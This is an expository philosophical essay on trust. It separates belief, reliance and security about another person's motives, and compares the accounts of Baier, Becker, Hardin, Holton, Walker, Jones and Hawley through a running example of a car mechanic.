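# Trust in others' motives, and what its loss does to reliance and belief

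## Belief, reliance and trust in motives

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on, but the everyday word covers more than that. People say they trust a forecast, a frozen lake, a babysitter and an old friend, and they may not mean the same thing in all four cases. Much of the modern philosophical work goes back to a 1986 paper by Annette Baier, who argued that trusting someone involves more than relying on them. Philosophers still disagree about what else it involves.

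The word "trust" lumps together several things that can occur separately. Credulity is the disposition to believe what another person says. It is not necessarily a fault, since even asking for directions requires some of it. Reliance is planning on the assumption that someone or something will perform. Trust in motives is security about why another person acts, for instance from goodwill or conscience. In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Lawrence Becker understood trust as roughly this last kind of security.

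Suppose a driver takes her car to a garage because the brakes squeal. The mechanic tells her the front pads are worn out, and she believes him. He says the car will be ready on Thursday, so she arranges to drive to her sister's on Friday, and now she is relying on him. She may also wonder whether he recommended the job because the pads need replacing or because it has been a slow week and he has rent to pay. If that question doesn't trouble her, she trusts his motives.

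Belief, reliance and trust in motives can each fail without the others failing. The mechanic might look carefully and still misdiagnose a squeal that came from a stone caught behind the disc. Then she has believed something false, though he meant well and finished on time. Or he might be honest and right about the pads, but the parts arrive late and she has to cancel her Friday trip. Or he might invent the fault, in which case her trust in his motives was misplaced.

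When a mechanic invents a fault, he also says something false, so the customer has reason to doubt his statements as well as his motives. Only the motive is bad if he tells every customer that their brake pads are worn out, because replacing pads is profitable, and this customer's pads happen to be worn out. What he told her was true, the work is good, the car is ready on time, and the invoice is correct. She would still have reason to mind if she learned how he decides what to say.

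Baier's two lectures, *Trust* (1991), describe a marriage with the same structure. A wife relies on her husband's fidelity, and she is right to, but only because she controls the money and is known to have reliable spies. She may not trust his motives at all.

### Reliance, disappointment and betrayal

The account of reliance as planning comes from the philosopher Richard Holton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports his view that, to rely on something happening, a person needs only to plan on it and "work around the supposition" that it will happen. She can do this even if she has doubts. The driver might think there is one chance in four that the Thursday date will be missed and still tell her sister to expect her.

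So reliance can go beyond belief, and the two also rest on different reasons. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that people rely on something because relying is worthwhile, but don't trust someone for that kind of reason. If only one garage is open before a holiday weekend, a driver has a good reason to rely on it, but this gives her no reason to think well of the mechanic.

Most philosophers nevertheless treat trust as reliance with something added. But Joshua Kelsall, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, defends an account of trust that does not rest on reliance, and *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* identifies trust with a belief, held towards someone as a responsible person, that can serve as grounds for relying on them. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because both sides agree that a person can rely without trusting.

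Baier's 1986 paper distinguished trust from mere reliance by the reaction that would fit if things went wrong, a test the later literature has used heavily. Trusting, Baier wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who relies on an alarm clock and oversleeps when it breaks. They may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed them. Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, uses a cup of coffee that fails to keep the drinker awake. Resenting the coffee would be confused, though it might be reasonable to resent the barista who served decaf by mistake.

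People use the word "trust" both for trust in someone's motives and for reliance on what they expect to happen. Someone who has forgotten her keys may "trust" that a colleague will be there to let her in, because he always comes in early. Paul Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* calls this the predictive sense of the word, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out well. If the colleague sleeps in that morning, he has not betrayed her.

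If the mechanic's new pads fail because of a casting flaw that nobody could have seen, the driver has grounds for frustration, and perhaps for a refund. If he made up the fault he claimed to find, she has grounds for something closer to resentment. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on honesty in people and AI systems, makes the same distinction: a failure of honesty warrants the reactions that fit a breach of trust, while a car breaking down warrants only frustration.

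Holton held that trusting someone involves a readiness to feel betrayed. The philosopher Karen Jones objected that people sometimes fail by pure accident, in which case feeling betrayed would be a mistake. So one has to know why a let-down happened to judge which reaction fits.

Betrayal should also not be defined too narrowly. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) requires both the pursuit of self-interest and an intention to harm. That would exclude a mechanic who invents a fault only for the money and would be sorry to hear that the customer had to cancel her trip. Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, argues that every betrayal is a breach of trust but that some breaches are not betrayals, which seems closer to how people talk. The broader notion of a breach is more useful here. A breach, unlike an honest failure, is conduct that gives reason to doubt someone's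 motives, whether or not it is dramatic enough to count as betrayal.

### Accepting vulnerability

Baier also held that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's power to harm one". Trusting the mechanic means leaving him some discretion and waiting to see how he has used it. If the driver instead stands beside the lift, measures the pads with her own gauge, and watches every bolt go back in, she will find out whether the brakes needed work, but his reasons for recommending it will hardly matter.

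Checking therefore reduces trust, at least past some point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows the friend's car all the way. By the end, the trust seems to be gone. Yet a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance can still trust the teenager, perhaps because insurance limits the parent's losses without monitoring the driver. Nobody has said exactly how much checking is too much, but a customer who asks to see the old brake pads is probably not accusing the mechanic of dishonesty.

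The parent and teenager are also an awkward case for Baier's test. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while believing that he may well abuse their trust, hoping that being treated as responsible will eventually make him so. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If he comes home late with the car damaged, the parents can hardly claim that he betrayed their confidence, because they never fully had confidence in him. Lending him the car still looks like trust, so the link between trust and betrayal holds usually but not always.

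### Competence and willingness

Depending on a person to do a job involves depending on both his competence and his willingness to do it. Competence is the skill and knowledge needed to do a task or report a fact correctly. Hawley, following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, notes that accepting someone's word likewise takes faith in both the speaker's competence and sincerity. A mechanic who gives a wrong diagnosis may be ignorant or lying, and a driver who knows nothing about brakes hears the same sentence either way.

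In the 1991 lectures, Baier remarks that "incompetence is more easily remedied than ill will" while discussing a John Updike story. A father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, into jumping into the deep end of a swimming pool, promises to catch him, and misses. Harold goes under, his father pulls him out, and his furious mother slaps the father. Throughout childhood, Harold continues to trust his father but distrusts his mother. Baier doesn't find this so strange, since the father had shown affection and wanted to share some fun, and had merely misjudged what the two of them could manage. The story isn't evidence of how real children react, but it is a believable illustration of how trust in someone's motives could survive a frightening failure.

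Competence and motive are not entirely separate, however. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz imagines a nephew with a brand-new law degree who begs to represent his relative in a difficult case. The relative doesn't doubt his commitment but turns him down because he is inexperienced. That needn't be distrust. But lawyers have a professional duty to know when a case is beyond them, and if the nephew ought to know that this one is, his offer starts to count against his motives as well as his skill.

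When a mechanic who has never worked on an electric car's brakes says "no problem" anyway and gets the diagnosis wrong, his mistake is an error of skill, but it is also some evidence that he doesn't much mind what happens to the customer. Whether a failure was an honest one depends partly on what the person knew about his own limits, which the customer can rarely tell.

### Trusting someone, and trusting someone to do something

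Most people would trust a neighbour to water the plants before they would trust them to look after a small child. Philosophers call this three-place trust, because it has the form "A trusts B to do X". Two-place trust has the form "A trusts B", with no particular task specified.

The majority view treats the three-place kind of trust as basic and defines the other kind in terms of it. Hawley, for example, defines trusting someone in general as relying on her to fulfil whatever commitments she may have. Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton add that hardly anybody would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her for some further thing, and suggest that trust may be similar. In *Trust within Limits*, D'Cruz proposes as a compromise that the basic form is trusting someone within a domain, such as car repairs or money.

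Whether trust is a three-place relation affects what follows when it is lost. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg wrote that "when I trust someone, it is *him* I trust", as opposed to certain things about him, and concluded that one cannot trust a person and still distrust him in some respects. If that is right, a driver who catches the mechanic inventing a fault has lost trust in the man himself, and her doubts would spread to everything else almost by definition. On the three-place view, her doubts might stop at the invoice, and she could go on trusting him to lock up the garage at night or to tell her the truth about his holiday. Whether lost trust spreads would then be an empirical question, which seems the better way to treat it.

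### Distrust and the absence of trust

Hawley separates three ways in which trust can be absent, and only one of them is distrust. She doesn't trust her neighbour to write her book chapter, but the neighbour never offered to, so the question of trust doesn't arise. If the neighbour offers to look after the garden, the question does arise, but Hawley may have no idea whether to trust her. If the neighbour promises to turn the music off at midnight, and has broken that promise every time before, Hawley distrusts her.

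Distrust is a wary or negative stance towards someone, and it implies a criticism that low expectations don't. Hawley has low expectations of her clapped-out car, but she distrusts certain politicians. Drawing on her work, D'Cruz notes that someone who has wrongly distrusted a friend owes an apology, while someone who has merely failed to count on a friend usually doesn't. For example, not asking a colleague for help because she is busy doesn't insult her.

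Faulkner, however, argues that where trust was the taken-for-granted background of a relationship, losing it leaves distrust rather than a neutral state. D'Cruz replies that this shows at most what happens when trust is lost, and that even then distrust need not follow. Suppose someone has admired a man's spotless record and then learns that he never had a feasible alternative to being reliable. She can no longer learn much about him from the record. She may go back to not knowing what he is like, without thinking badly of him, and may sensibly keep relying on him in the meantime.

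D'Cruz seems to have the stronger argument, and the middle state matters for the driver. After a late repair, she could distrust the mechanic or merely be less sure that her car will be ready on Thursday. Recording only a drop in her "trust" would not distinguish between the two.

### The one-way claim

Losing trust in someone's motives also reduces reliance on them and belief in what they say, but a person can stop relying on or believing someone and still trust their motives. A driver who discovers that her mechanic invented a fault will doubt his next diagnosis and take her car elsewhere. If he only returned the car late or made an honest mistake, she may still think he is a decent man.

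The claim has some intuitive appeal, but its two halves need separate tests. The outward half is about what happens to belief and reliance after a breach. Baier's example of the suspicious wife shows that reliance can continue without trust in motives as long as something else, such as money and spies, keeps the other person's behavior in check. So the outward half can only be a claim about what tends to happen, and about whether people have good reason to extend their doubts about motives to belief and reliance.

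The reverse claim, that doubt need not spread from failures and false statements back to motives, is so weak that a single forgiving customer would confirm it. It would be more useful to test the stronger claim that people who can see a failure was honest generally don't change their view of the other person's motives. That claim would be in doubt if people routinely inferred bad motives from plain mistakes, or if a fifth late repair in a row reasonably began to look like not caring.

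## Becker's account of trust as security about motives

The one-way claim owes much to Becker's *Trust as Noncognitive Security about Motives* (1996). Becker described trust as a sense of security about another person's motives. This security is noncognitive in his account, meaning that it is an attitude or feeling rather than a belief that the other person is trustworthy.

Becker's paper came last in a symposium on trust in the journal *Ethics*. Karen Jones opened the symposium by arguing that trust is an attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, followed with a paper on trustworthiness. He resisted attempts to "moralize" trust and wrote at length about devices that commit people to keeping their word. *Creating Trust* (1998), an essay in business ethics, objects that such devices are substitutes for commitment.

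Hardin was closer to the mainstream. Social and political theorists of the period often treated trust as a way of managing risk, and the sociologist James Coleman defined it in 1990 as placing a bet. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, quotes the claim that the "dominant social science conception" treats trust as a belief about outcomes. He supposes it was dominant because it suits rational choice theory, which models people as choosing whatever best serves their goals. On this conception, a person can "trust" a debtor to pay simply because the debtor fears the consequences of not paying, though Becker would presumably have called that reliance.

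### Cognitive and noncognitive trust

Cognitive theories treat trust as a belief or expectation about someone, which evidence can support. A driver who reads forty reviews of a garage and concludes that the mechanic is probably honest has this kind of trust. Some sociologists, including Anthony Giddens, thought that evidence was never quite enough and that trust also required a leap of faith. On their account, the driver knows that the mechanic might cheat her but puts the thought aside. On Becker's view, as described in *The Roots of Trust* (Mújdricza, 2019), the truster feels secure and doesn't perceive the risk, so she has no such thought to put aside.

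This seems to conflict with the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to both Becker and Baier, that anyone who trusts must accept some vulnerability. But the two may be compatible. The philosopher Olli Lagerspetz argued that only an onlooker sees trusting as taking a risk. The driver's brother, who has had bad luck with garages, can see that she is exposed, and she is exposed even if she never thinks about it.

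Mújdricza reports that the sense of security Becker describes involves conscientiousness and reciprocity as well as affection. It could therefore be enough for the driver to feel that the mechanic does right by his customers, even if she doesn't imagine that he is fond of her.

### Credulity, reliance and security

Mújdricza quotes two remarks of Becker's that help separate this security from other things people call trust. One is that competence "connects with the issue of reliance". If so, discovering that the mechanic is hopeless with electric cars is a reason not to bring him one, but it doesn't settle what sort of man he is. The other is that lies and mistakes don't damage trust "insofar as I construe them as well meant or innocent".

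A lie can leave trust unharmed. Suppose that, because of the late repair, the driver doesn't reach her sister's house until one in the morning, and her sister says, falsely, that she was up anyway. If the driver finds out, she may become a little less credulous and stop believing what her sister says about bedtimes. But it would be odd if she felt any less secure about her sister's motives, so her trust would be unchanged.

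The division into credulity, reliance and security about motives is a reconstruction from remarks like these and may be tidier than Becker's own view.

As the word "construe" implies, trust is protected by how the truster sees the lie or mistake, even if she sees it wrongly. A suspicious customer can take a mechanic's honest misdiagnosis for a swindle and stop trusting him, while a skilful swindler may keep his customers' trust for years. So the one-way claim concerns failures that people take to be innocent, and it leaves open how well people can tell which failures are innocent.

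The remark about competence also affects whether the one-way claim seems true. Jones included competence among the things a truster is optimistic about. On her definition, a mechanic who badly botches a job damages trust almost automatically, so the claim looks false. On Becker's, the botched job bears on reliance, so part of the claim is true by definition. No definition of "trust" can settle the more interesting question of whether people who have just discovered that someone is incompetent still feel secure about his motives.

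### The one-way claim in steps

The claim depends on at least five premises. Some are conceptual (about what the terms mean), some are psychological (testable by experiment), and some are normative (about what people have good reason to think or do). The list is a reconstruction, and only the first two premises draw directly on Becker's remarks.

1. Security about someone's motives is distinct from believing what they say and from relying on what they do, and it doesn't include a judgement of their competence. (Conceptual)
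2. People who see a failure or a false statement as innocent generally stay secure about the other person's motives. (Psychological)
3. An innocent failure gives little or no reason to doubt someone's motives. (Normative)
4. People who lose their security about someone's motives generally become less willing to rely on that person and to believe what they say. (Psychological)
5. Evidence of bad motives gives people good reason to become less willing, because someone who would exploit them in one matter may do so in another. (Normative)

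If all five hold, the one-way claim is true, and people are often reasonable to let their doubts spread.

Either the psychological or the normative premise could be true without the other. People might generalise wildly from a single betrayal, so that their doubts spread further than they should, or they might keep believing a charming liar long after they had reason to stop. It is also unclear how far doubts ought to spread. A surgeon who cheats at cards may be scrupulous in the operating theatre, and D'Cruz leaves open whether distrust characteristically spreads to several areas of a person's life or can stay in one. Mújdricza counts Becker among the philosophers who see trust as two-place, a view that makes a wide spread of doubt look natural.

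If trust is a feeling, losing it isn't in itself a reason for anything. A driver who wakes up after a bad night feeling uneasy about her mechanic has learned nothing new about her brakes. Only evidence of a breach, such as an invoice for a part he never fitted, gives her a reason to doubt his diagnosis. The claim that people reasonably extend their doubts therefore depends on why they stopped feeling secure, and a purely noncognitive account of trust can't explain that.

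### Security that comes before belief

Becker's account requires that people can feel secure without a belief behind that security, and infants are the obvious example. Mackenzie (2020), in *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, explains that Baier thought infants' basic trust in their parents was automatic and unchosen. A baby presumably has no opinion about whether its parents are trustworthy. But an infant's trust in its parents is very different from an adult's trust in a garage. *Creating Trust* treats this simple trust as only one variety, and compares mature trust to a religious faith punctuated by doubt. A couple who have got through an affair may trust each other again while aware of the risk, so it would be wrong to call their trust an absence of perceived risk.

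Jones's notion of basal security, introduced in *Trust and Terror* (2004), works better for adults. She later described it as "a generalized underlying affective stance towards the prospect of risk" from other people. According to Mackenzie, two people facing the same degree of risk can experience it differently. Someone with high basal security won't regard it as a threat, while someone with low basal security "lives in continual awareness of her own vulnerability".

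On Becker's account, a person's sense of security can vary while her beliefs stay the same. For example, a woman whose first husband deceived her might remarry, believe that her second husband is faithful, and be willing to bet a lot of money on it, yet still tense when his phone buzzes at dinner. Her estimate of him is sound, but she lacks a sense of security, and more evidence might not give her one. The case is imaginary, but it seems familiar enough to challenge the idea that trust is only a belief.

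Jones supports her account with attachment theory, the psychological study of how early bonds with caregivers affect later relationships. She suggests that people with secure attachments tend to show characteristic patterns of trust, while people with insecure or avoidant attachments are more likely to be wary and watch for danger.

The philosopher Andrew Kirton has also written about trust and attachment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from his 2020 paper that fits the idea well. After a navy veteran's ship sank, he and other enlisted men were struggling in the water while the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, but they did their duty, and he felt betrayed. The rescuers were competent and had kept their commitments. It seems he had counted on his life mattering to them, and he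 is unlikely to have calculated the odds of that while in the water.

There is also a more abstract argument that some trust has to come first. Suppose a mechanic mentions that he checked the brake hoses while he had the wheels off. This sounds conscientious to a customer who trusts him, but a customer who doesn't may hear it as an attempt to sell her more work. If trust affects how people interpret the facts, they can't have got all of their trust from the facts, and Lagerspetz concluded that they must trust at first.

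That argument proves less than it appears to. Someone who reasons entirely in probabilities also has to start with some estimate before any evidence comes in, and that estimate is still a belief. The example of the remarried woman supports Becker's account better, because her belief conflicts with her sense of security.

### Hardin's objection

Hardin took trust to be a belief, roughly that the other person has an interest in looking after one's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that a rational truster makes "a rough estimate" of whether someone will be trustworthy and updates it on new evidence. This leads to the objection, against any noncognitive theory, that a feeling of security without grounds is not trust in anyone. Basal security looks especially open to this objection because it is a stance towards people in general and might be no more than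 a cheerful temperament.

If a pill made the driver feel perfectly secure about everybody she met, it would be strange to say that she had come to trust her mechanic. He probably wouldn't be flattered if he heard about the pill. Similarly, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi says that people who receive therapeutic trust can fairly complain that nobody has much confidence in them.

Hardin thought that people learn to trust, drawing on the psychologist Erik Erikson, who traced basic trust to an infant's earliest experiences with its caregiver. What looks like security before belief might then come from a great deal of early evidence. Mújdricza replies that the capacity to trust is innate, but Becker doesn't need so strong a claim. A dog bite at the age of four can leave a man afraid of dogs for life, even if he knows that the spaniel next door is harmless. The bite caused the fear, but the fear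 isn't an estimate of how often dogs bite. Early care could produce a sense of security in much the same way.

The best reply to the main objection is that Hardin may be right about when trust is reasonable and still wrong about what trust is. Mackenzie discusses Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest*, about Ruth, a widow in her mid-seventies who lives alone on the Australian coast. A stranger named Frida arrives with a suitcase and says the government has sent her as a carer. She soon takes over Ruth's banking and moves into the house. Ruth has almost no grounds for confidence in her, and at one point is certain that Frida is lying. Frida eventually steals from her.

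A reviewer asked whether Ruth trusted Frida at all or only depended on her. Mackenzie answered that Frida admits to having betrayed Ruth, which suggests that Ruth had trusted her. Ruth thinks she probably never trusted Frida, though by that stage she doesn't trust herself either. The case is unclear, but Ruth's lack of good grounds for trust doesn't seem to rule it out, since people do trust swindlers, often on very little evidence.

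Becker's word "construe" suggests how to treat the remaining case, the pill. Perhaps trust can begin without grounds, so long as the truster could lose it for the right sort of reason. If the driver would stay calm while watching the mechanic slash her tyres, she is sedated and doesn't trust him. But if the pill only removed a baseless worry, and she would be furious about the tyres, it seems fair to call her attitude trust.

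This reply makes the theory less purely noncognitive, since construing a lie as well meant involves making a judgement about it, but that is probably worth accepting. *A paradigm-based explanation of trust* reaches a similar compromise, starting from the view that trust is cognitive in its paradigm form. It allows that people can act on a presumption of trustworthiness before they believe it, and that doing so can help the belief to form.

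The one-way claim doesn't depend on Becker being right in this dispute. Suppose trust is just an estimate, as Hardin thought. To use invented numbers, say the driver starts out 90% confident that her mechanic means well, that well-meaning mechanics finish one repair in four late, and that mechanics who don't care about their customers finish two in five late. One late repair then lowers her confidence to about 85%. If well-meaning mechanics never invent faults, catching him inventing one lowers it to zero. So a belief can be far more sensitive to a breach than to a failure, even when no feelings are involved.

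The two theories differ on repeated failures. If each repair is independent evidence, five late ones in a row lower the driver's confidence to about 46%, and on Hardin's view she should be worried. On Becker's view she could feel as secure as ever after all five, as long as she still saw the delays as innocent.

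## Rival accounts of what is trusted in a person

Philosophers who think trust is about motives disagree over whether the relevant motive is goodwill, a certain kind of self-interest, or a readiness to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on you. Others think motives don't matter as long as people keep their commitments. These accounts differ over what counts as a breach of trust, so they also differ over how far doubt should spread after one.

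The accounts disagree about a slightly different mechanic. Suppose the council sends inspectors disguised as customers to local garages, and fines any mechanic who invents a fault. The driver's mechanic has given her honest advice for three years. Then his former apprentice tells her that he is honest only because he fears the inspectors, and that without them he would sell new brake pads to everyone who came in. Assume the apprentice is right. Everything the mechanic told the driver was still true, and she has never paid for a part she didn't need.

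Suppose an unnecessary brake job would earn a mechanic £200, one customer in twenty is an inspector, and the fine is £5,000. Inventing a fault would cost him £250 in fines on average, so he tells the truth. If the council halves the number of inspections, the average cost falls to £125, and he has a reason to start cheating.

Risk-assessment views, as Karen Jones calls them, treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, for whatever reason. On these views, the driver has learned nothing that should reduce her trust in the mechanic today. She should watch the council's budget, but his motives matter only insofar as they help her predict what he will do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' objection that these views do not try to distinguish trust from reliance. Most other theories try to draw that distinction.

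### Goodwill

Baier thought trust was reliance on another person's goodwill. On her account, to trust someone is to rely on them to act out of concern for you or for something you have left in their care, rather than out of fear. In *The Value of Trust*, Simpson (2023) mentions her example of shops that need security guards to stop people poisoning the food. Customers can rely on the guards, but if a shop needs guards for that, its customers have already lost trust in one another.

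The goodwill view explains why people care about motives even when nothing has gone wrong. In *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, Kelsall (2022) imagines that John tells a secret to Charlie, supposedly one of his closest friends. Charlie keeps the secret, but he doesn't like John and only wants to stay in his favour because John is rich and well connected. John would be hurt to learn this and reluctant to trust Charlie again. Baier could explain his reaction by saying that John was counting on Charlie's goodwill and never had it.

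Goodwill also requires some judgement. In another of Baier's examples, someone creeps up on a person in the library stacks and grabs her from behind, sincerely hoping to teach her to be more careful. He means well but still breaches her trust.

But people often trust those who bear them no particular goodwill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor's professional judgement while knowing that the doctor finds him irritating. A doctor who was fonder of him might even be worse, if kindness made her slow to give him bad news. In her early work, Jones replied by counting conscientiousness and similar motives as goodwill, so the irritated doctor could still qualify. She later abandoned the idea because it turned goodwill into "a meaningless catchall". That seems a little harsh, since even the broad version excludes fear of a fine and so is still relevant to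 the mechanic's case.

On either version, the driver's trust should end when she believes the apprentice. It was misplaced from the start, although it never harmed her. She can keep relying on the mechanic, because the inspectors are still at work and his next diagnosis is as likely to be honest as his last. But she should doubt him in matters where only his goodwill protects her. For example, if she usually keeps her house key on the same ring as her car key, she should probably take it off before she leaves the car with him.

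### Encapsulated interest

Hardin's account works even between people who know little about each other's feelings. On this view, someone is typically trustworthy because he wants the relationship to continue, so his own interests "encapsulate" yours. Festenstein (2020), in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, stresses that for Hardin it isn't enough that two people happen to want the same thing.

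Suppose the driver's future business is worth £1,500 to a mechanic, and that he has a one in five chance of losing it if he sells her the unnecessary £200 job. Cheating her would cost him £300 on average, more than the job brings in, so he has a reason to be honest. Plenty of people deal with their garage, dentist and landlord on roughly these terms without being friends, and it seems pedantic to deny that they trust one another.

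The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a sexist employer as a counterexample to Hardin's account. He treats his female employees reasonably well because he wants them to stay, but he wants them to stay so that he can daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in his not seeing them that way, but since they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest without endangering the relationship. He serves enough of their other interests to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but they would say he wasn't trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

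A defender of Hardin could reply that trust concerns particular matters, so the women can trust their employer to pay them on time but not to respect them. That is right but incomplete, because a woman who learned the truth would probably not describe herself as trusting him about anything, even if she was sure her wages would arrive and relied on them.

Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, raises a different difficulty, about dealings that will not be repeated. He discusses the Trust Game, an experiment in which one player has, say, £100 and can send any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is quadrupled, and the second player decides how much to return. He has an interest in being fair only if the two will keep playing. If both know which round is the last, he has no such interest in that round, and the same reasoning then undermines all the earlier rounds. Yet people mostly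 cooperate in one-off games. Hardin can explain why a garage treats its regulars well, but not why it might also give honest advice to a stranger who breaks down two hundred miles from home.

Hardin's account gives an odd result for the fearful mechanic. He cares about avoiding a fine, not about keeping the driver's business, so his interest merely coincides with hers and he isn't trustworthy in Hardin's sense. He would be if he were afraid of losing her as a customer. Baier wrote that she trusted her plumber not to do a "subversive" job. An article in The Hedgehog Review (2001) objects that this isn't quite true, because she knows that if he did she would drop him, warn her neighbours and complain. Hardin could call that trust, at least if the plumber wants to keep her business.

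It makes some sense to treat the two fears differently. A mechanic who wants the driver to come back has a reason to fix whatever bothers her, while one who fears inspectors has a reason to fix only what they check. But Hardin's account also implies that trust can collapse without any wrongdoing. On that account, a driver who hears that her mechanic is selling up and moving to Spain should be warier of everything he recommends, even if he has always been honest with her.

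### The participant stance

Confidence tricksters are a problem for any theory on which trust is simply reliance on goodwill. Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* gives the example of Maria, who tells her flatmate Izzy that she has a deadline and can't afford to pay her back yet, so Izzy buys her dinner. Both statements are lies. Maria relied on Izzy's goodwill, but it would be strange to say that she trusted Izzy.

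The philosopher Zac Cogley argues that trusters, unlike tricksters, think the other person owes them goodwill. Holton argues that trust combines reliance with what he calls the participant stance, which means treating someone as responsible for what she does, so that gratitude and resentment make sense. Maria treats Izzy more like a vending machine. If the lie fails, she may be annoyed, but it would make little sense for her to feel betrayed.

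Hawley objected that the stance Holton describes is too common to distinguish trust from reliance. Her partner might rely on her to cook dinner every night, and be grateful to her for it, without being entitled to feel betrayed when she doesn't. Holton can answer that his account requires a readiness to feel betrayed, so on his view, too, the partner doesn't trust her to cook. That answers the example but doesn't explain when such a readiness is justified.

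Holton's account doesn't settle what the driver should do about the fearful mechanic, because trust on that account depends on her attitude as well as his conduct. It seems she could resent him, which would mean that she still saw him as someone who ought to know better, or she could start treating him as a piece of equipment that works as long as the council maintains it. Only the second response abandons the participant stance altogether.

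### Normative expectations

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea by distinguishing what people expect others to do from what they expect *of* them. A driver who has used a bad garage for years may expect it to overcharge her and still expect fair prices of it. Walker holds that trust involves what people expect of others, and people feel betrayed when others fail to act as they should. This explains how people can trust strangers, whose feelings they usually don't know.

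Walker accepts an unusually wide range of motives as compatible with trustworthiness, including pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation, and "fear of penalties for poor performance". So the driver can go on trusting the fearful mechanic, because he owes her honest advice and she is getting it. Her trust is still more than a risk assessment. If the inspections stopped and he cheated her, Walker could say that the driver was right to feel betrayed, and not merely unlucky.

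Charlie is an awkward case for Walker because he kept John's secret, as he should have. She could adopt Cogley's view that people who trust expect goodwill as something they are owed. On that view, Charlie did fail John, because friends owe each other goodwill as well as silence. But if friends can owe a motive, perhaps mechanics can too. How we judge the fearful mechanic would then depend on what customers are entitled to, though most would probably be satisfied if he told them the truth.

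People can also trust others to do more than they owe. Bennett (2021), in *Demoralising Trust*, describes two colleagues organising a conference. One may trust the other to do a good job, including thinking carefully about how to introduce the speakers, and may stop trusting a colleague who does only the minimum. Bennett uses the example against theories on which trusting people means expecting them to meet their obligations, but it also seems to count against Walker.

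On Walker's view, a breach of trust is a failure to do as one should. The fearful mechanic hasn't committed one yet. If he does, the driver should also doubt that he will meet his other duties, especially those he wouldn't be penalized for neglecting.

### Being counted on

In later work, Jones emphasizes how a person responds to being counted on, as do Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit in their joint work. When the driver makes clear that she is depending on the mechanic, she gives him a reason to be honest, and he is trustworthy if he finds that reason compelling. He might do so out of fondness, conscience or a sense of duty. Jones rules out ill will and indifference, because a mechanic who hated the driver or didn't care about her would be unlikely to see her dependence as a reason to be honest.

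Faulkner defends a similar view. One of his examples of trust is not asking for a second quote when a mechanic says that a car needs a lot of work. He argues that a trustworthy person acts because someone is depending on him. A person who acts to earn praise may do the same thing, but for the wrong reason. Relying on someone because he fears sanctions can likewise be reasonable, but it isn't trust.

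This view is attractive partly because it allows a person to be trustworthy without doing what he was asked to do. In one of Faulkner's examples, a thirsty traveller asks for water from the well in front of a house. The owner refuses and goes inside, and the traveller decides that the owner is untrustworthy. But some livestock had fallen into the well and died, and the owner has gone to fetch clean water from a tank at the back. He is responding well to the traveller's need, though his refusal looked like a breach of trust. A customer might be equally unfair to a mechanic who refuses to do a cheap repair because he thinks it is dangerous.

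The main counterexample is another case of manipulation. Bennett imagines someone who has missed work without an excuse and tells a soft-hearted colleague that she could lose her job unless he covers for her. She relies on him to be moved by the fact that she is counting on him, but she is exploiting his good nature rather than trusting him. McGeer and Pettit can partly answer this, because they say that a truster expects the other person to choose "voluntarily", and a guilt trip puts pressure on that choice, though the colleague could still refuse. The theory also struggles with people who don't know that anyone is trusting them, which Baier thought was often the case.

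The fearful mechanic clearly fails this test. He gives the driver honest advice because she might be an inspector, and he would give the same advice if she weren't depending on him. Once she finds this out, she should no longer trust him, and she should doubt him in anything she depends on him for that nobody checks.

Some lapses should reduce trust only in certain circumstances. McGeer and Pettit distinguish how often someone responds to trust from how easily something can disrupt the response. Kelsall illustrates this with a strongman who can lift enormous weights but runs away from mice. A mechanic who cares about his customers but lies when his boss pressures him has a similar weakness. A customer who catches him lying has more reason to doubt him when he is under pressure than at other times.

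### Commitments

Hawley's theory departs furthest from the idea that trust is about motives. For Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. To be trustworthy, they need only act in line with that commitment, "regardless of motive". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. Someone who relies on the leftovers has no complaint if there aren't any one day. But if the two of them enjoy eating together and have started talking about the next day's lunch, the person who goes without might fairly expect an apology, because the colleague now seems to have a commitment.

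Hawley's theory fits much of ordinary life. Festenstein notes that you can trust a tennis opponent to play fairly even if she would love to humiliate you. The theory also explains distrust better than Baier's does, since people can distrust someone for being careless without suspecting any ill will.

On this view the fearful mechanic is trustworthy. Anyone who runs a garage has presumably committed to giving honest advice, and he has kept that commitment. The discovery should change nothing, except that the driver now has a reason to keep track of council inspections.

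According to Kelsall, Hawley thinks a trustworthy person needs the competence to keep commitments and the sense to avoid making ones they can't keep. A well-meaning mechanic who keeps promising a car for Thursday and finishing it on Monday is therefore untrustworthy. This almost reverses the one-way claim, because repeated honest failures damage trust while a bad motive behind a kept promise does not.

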